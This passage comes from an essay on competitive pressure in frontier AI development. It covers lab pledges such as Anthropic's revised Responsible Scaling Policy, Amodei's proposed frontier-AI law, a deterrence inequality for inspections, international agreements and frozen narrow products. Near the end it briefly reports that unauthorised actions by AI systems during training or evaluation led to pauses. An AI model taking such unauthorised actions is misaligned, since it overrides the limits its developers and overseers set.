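Altman and Brockman complain that they increasingly have to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. They published OpenAI's progress in perplexity as a first step towards a shared measure. The result in *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that publishing progress could backfire, because developers may be more tempted to take risks if they can all see exactly how close their rivals are.

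Developers can partly avoid this problem by disclosing only whether they have respected their limits. Each firm needs to know this about the others to keep an agreement, but it doesn't need to know how capable their models are. An independent inspector could examine a firm's training records and report only whether it complied. With access to the environment generator, logs and checkpoints, the inspector could also check a curriculum cap, which would be nearly impossible from outside.

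### Pledges, laws and international agreements

#### Voluntary pledges

The main weakness of a pledge is that the firm can change it. Many people took Anthropic's early Responsible Scaling Policy as a binding commitment to pause if the company's safeguards were inadequate, although the policy always allowed revisions. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pause commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is almost exactly what the third premise predicts.

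The new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) publicly lists safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, though missing them would reflect poorly on the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also promised a report on risks every three to six months. These reports give outsiders something to criticise, but they do not stop a training run.

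Anthropic still held back training later in the same year, but without the pledge, each decision was left to the company's judgement at the time. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the measures Anthropic announced in November are experiments, not permanent commitments. Rivals therefore can't learn much from them about how Anthropic will behave next year.

#### Domestic laws

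Amodei himself thinks self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. Diario TI summarises the five principles he proposes for a law that would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training or use that carried an unacceptable risk.
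- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.
- Models could not pass certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved correspondingly.

Amodei prefers these thresholds to a limit on computing power and would let a qualified agency set them, but he doesn't propose any values. Thresholds suit open-ended training better than compute limits because a better curriculum can make a model more capable with the same amount of compute. But they depend on tests, which can saturate or miss an ability.

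A law can change the result of the two-firm game. If an inspector catches a violation with probability $q$ and the fine is $f$, a firm gains by breaking the limit only if

$$x > 2 + qf.$$

With $x = 3$, the expected fine $qf$ must exceed 1 for stopping to be the better choice. If the inspector catches half of all violations, any fine above 2 is enough. If the inspector catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 10, which is more than the whole market is worth. Good inspection can therefore deter violations more effectively than heavy fines, particularly since a bankrupt firm can't pay.

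thezvi supports much of the proposal but suspects companies could easily write a risk report that satisfied the rules without being honest. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects a complete pause because he fears authoritarian states would build such systems first. He also thinks developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

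#### An agreement between countries

A national law leaves foreign competitors free to continue. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a 90-day delay in overall progress would use up between a quarter and half of that lead. The proposed wait would use up less because companies could continue other research, but it would apply again to each much more capable model. In his September essay, he proposed that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The controls would reduce how much of its lead the United States lost by slowing down, but they may also make China less willing to cooperate.

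OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already outlined a stronger arrangement. Countries or developers would agree on how much the most advanced AI could improve each year, and an organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect the largest projects. It could track computing power and energy use, which are hard to hide in a large data centre.

Such tracking would help to verify a pause in very large training runs. It would be much less useful for enforcing limits on curricula, because a meter can't show whether a model is practising only circuit design or everything. Inspectors would have to examine the tasks and test the checkpoints, and governments may refuse to let foreigners do that with systems they consider vital to national security.

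A verified agreement would in theory be the most effective remedy, since it could make all the competing firms stop together, but it is also the hardest to achieve. Domestic rules with real inspection are a more realistic way to restrain firms in the same country, and voluntary pauses can deal with immediate problems while legislators debate new rules.

### Keeping one product narrow

The 2026 pauses were mainly about whether developers should keep training or testing their most capable models. The circuit firm faces a different choice because it can sell a small, frozen circuit designer while it keeps training its general model. It would then lose customers only if the rival's extra training produced noticeably better circuits or other features those customers wanted.

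The second possibility is the greater threat. Most customers probably wouldn't change supplier for circuits that are 1% more efficient, so $x$ would be small and the firm could keep its product as it is. But they might change for a service that designs the circuit, writes its software and orders the parts. In translation, general models similarly took over work that Drexler had expected specialised systems to do. Competition therefore pushes firms more to broaden a service than to keep training it.

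Competitive pressure to keep open-ended training running is weakest where customers need a certified product with one function. A hospital that buys a program to read scans gains little if the program can also do unrelated tasks, and the legal duties that apply to changed systems also give the manufacturer a reason to keep it stable. The pressure is strongest for general office assistants, which appeal to customers mainly because one product can do many jobs.

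Customers can also verify that a product is frozen more easily than they can verify that the firm has paused training. The firm can have an auditor test one set of weights and record a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if any weight changes. Anyone with access to the installed file can later check that its fingerprint matches. If the model runs on the firm's servers, the auditor needs access to them, but that is still simpler than proving that the firm is not training a model anywhere.

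Selling a narrow product does not slow the development of the general model behind it. The unauthorised actions that led to the summer and September pauses all took place during training or evaluation, so they could have happened even if every product on sale had been a bounded service. If the circuit firm sells a small designer but trains its general model without limits, it still needs safeguards for that model, and its customers cannot provide them.
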